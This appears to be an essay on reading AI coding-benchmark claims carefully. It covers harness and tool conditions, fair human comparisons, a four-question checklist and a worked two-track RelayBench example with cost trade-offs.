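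Developers can also report different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work in a terminal, Anthropic reports 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI reports 21.4%. Vellum, a software company, reports that Anthropic's scores have standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI's table has no uncertainty intervals, so a reader who saw only that table couldn't judge whether a difference of this size was due to chance.

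A copied score still reflects the conditions of the original test. Digital Applied notes that for Fable 5's release, Anthropic took competitors' figures from the competitors' own documents and did not rerun the tests. In a table by R&D World (2026) that draws on these documents, GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score is "83.4 with Codex CLI" and Claude Opus 4.8's is 82.7. The note about the harness is enough to keep a careful reader from treating the 0.7-point gap as a difference between models.

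### Comparing models with people

Human scores need the same care. ARC Prize reports that on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Counting actions is a reasonable way to measure how efficiently a player explores a game, but it leaves out the thinking between moves. A model could compute for an hour before each move and still use fewer actions, so the result doesn't support claims about speed or cost.

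The most common mismatch in programming benchmarks is giving people an interpreter but not giving the model one. A programmer who tests a Brainfuck program 20 times before submitting it has taken a different test from a model that gets one answer. For RelayBench, experienced programmers who have never used Relay could take the test with the same language guide as the models. In the single-answer track, they would write in a plain editor that can't run code and submit once. They could keep notes on paper, because the model may reason before it answers. In the shell track, they would use the same sandbox as the models.

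Some differences between the conditions for people and models will remain. People don't have token limits, so the designer should report their hours and pay beside the models' time and cost. The designer also has to describe the participants, since students and engineers who program factory machines for a living would set very different standards. Paying people to attempt all 300 problems may cost too much, but a random sample of 50 would do, as long as the models' scores in the comparison come from the same 50.

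### Four questions about a claim

Someone reading a claim about a coding benchmark can check it with four questions:

1. Did the scores come from the same tool condition?
2. If there is a human score, did the people have the same tools, reference material and number of attempts?
3. Does the headline name an ability that the test isolates?
4. Would the result change a decision?

Someone might claim that "models cannot program in unfamiliar languages" and cite the single-pass scores from EsoLang-Bench as evidence. The comparison with Python passes the first question, because the models were allowed one answer in every language. There are no human scores, so the evidence can't show that models do worse than people. The claim fails the third question because programming normally includes running code and fixing it, which the test ruled out, and because deliberately obscure languages are a poor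 sample of unfamiliar ones. On the fourth question, the claim might lead a company with its own in-house language to decide against a coding agent, even though the agent results suggest the opposite.

The evidence supports this version: "Allowed one answer per problem and unable to run code, none of five models solved more than 5 of 80 short problems in any of five deliberately obscure languages. A later agent that could run code and write generators solved 79 of the 80 in Brainfuck." A shorter headline, "Models rarely write working Brainfuck without running it", is also true of the models tested.

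The second sentence is "model A beats model B at coding". Suppose it rests on these RelayBench results:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer track | 46.0% | 52.0% | B leads by 6.0 points (1.5 to 10.5) |
| Shared-shell track | 71.5% | 66.0% | A leads by 5.5 points (1.4 to 9.6) |
| Cost per attempt in the shell | $0.94 | $0.41 | |

The conditions match within each row, and nobody has made a comparison with people. But "coding" is far too broad a term for results from one invented language, and A leads in only one of the two tracks. A better sentence is: "When both models could test their programs in the same shell, A's solve rate on RelayBench was 5.5 percentage points higher than B's, at more than twice the cost. B scored higher than A when both had to answer once without tools."

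The cost of a failure determines whether A's lead should change a decision. On 100 tasks, A would cost $53 more than B and fail about 5.5 fewer times. If a company's engineer has to spend an hour on each failure, at $80 an hour, A saves the company about $440 in wages and is the better choice. If the company can discard failed programs, it may prefer B.

### The objection that tracks confuse buyers

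A manager choosing a coding agent may not want to read about harness versions and submission limits. A report with two tracks and a different winner in each looks evasive, and a single score is much easier to present to a purchasing committee.

For the two models above, though, the single score would be almost useless, because it hides the one difference that would help a buyer choose. A averages 58.75% over the two tracks and B averages 59.0%, so a buyer would conclude that they are equally good. But a company that wants an agent for its factory programs should seriously consider A, and one that wants suggestions as its engineers type should seriously consider B.

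A model's overall index score can hide how it does on particular tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a broad index but about the same on a separate index for coding agents. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the broad index and lost three on the coding one compared with GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of that loss came from a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, where Sol more often left out key facts. A buyer who wants an agent to write code rather than answer questions has less reason to worry about the drop.

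The objection is partly right about the way results are usually laid out. Reuel and colleagues show the same record in two forms. Researchers see the missing settings by name, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." RelayBench could similarly ask visitors whether their product can run code, then show them the matching track first.

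Extra tracks also give developers more chances to advertise the one they win. RelayBench can limit this by keeping to two main tracks, requiring every entrant to run both, and publishing both scores side by side. It should add a third track only to answer a question that some buyer or researcher has and that the first two can't settle.
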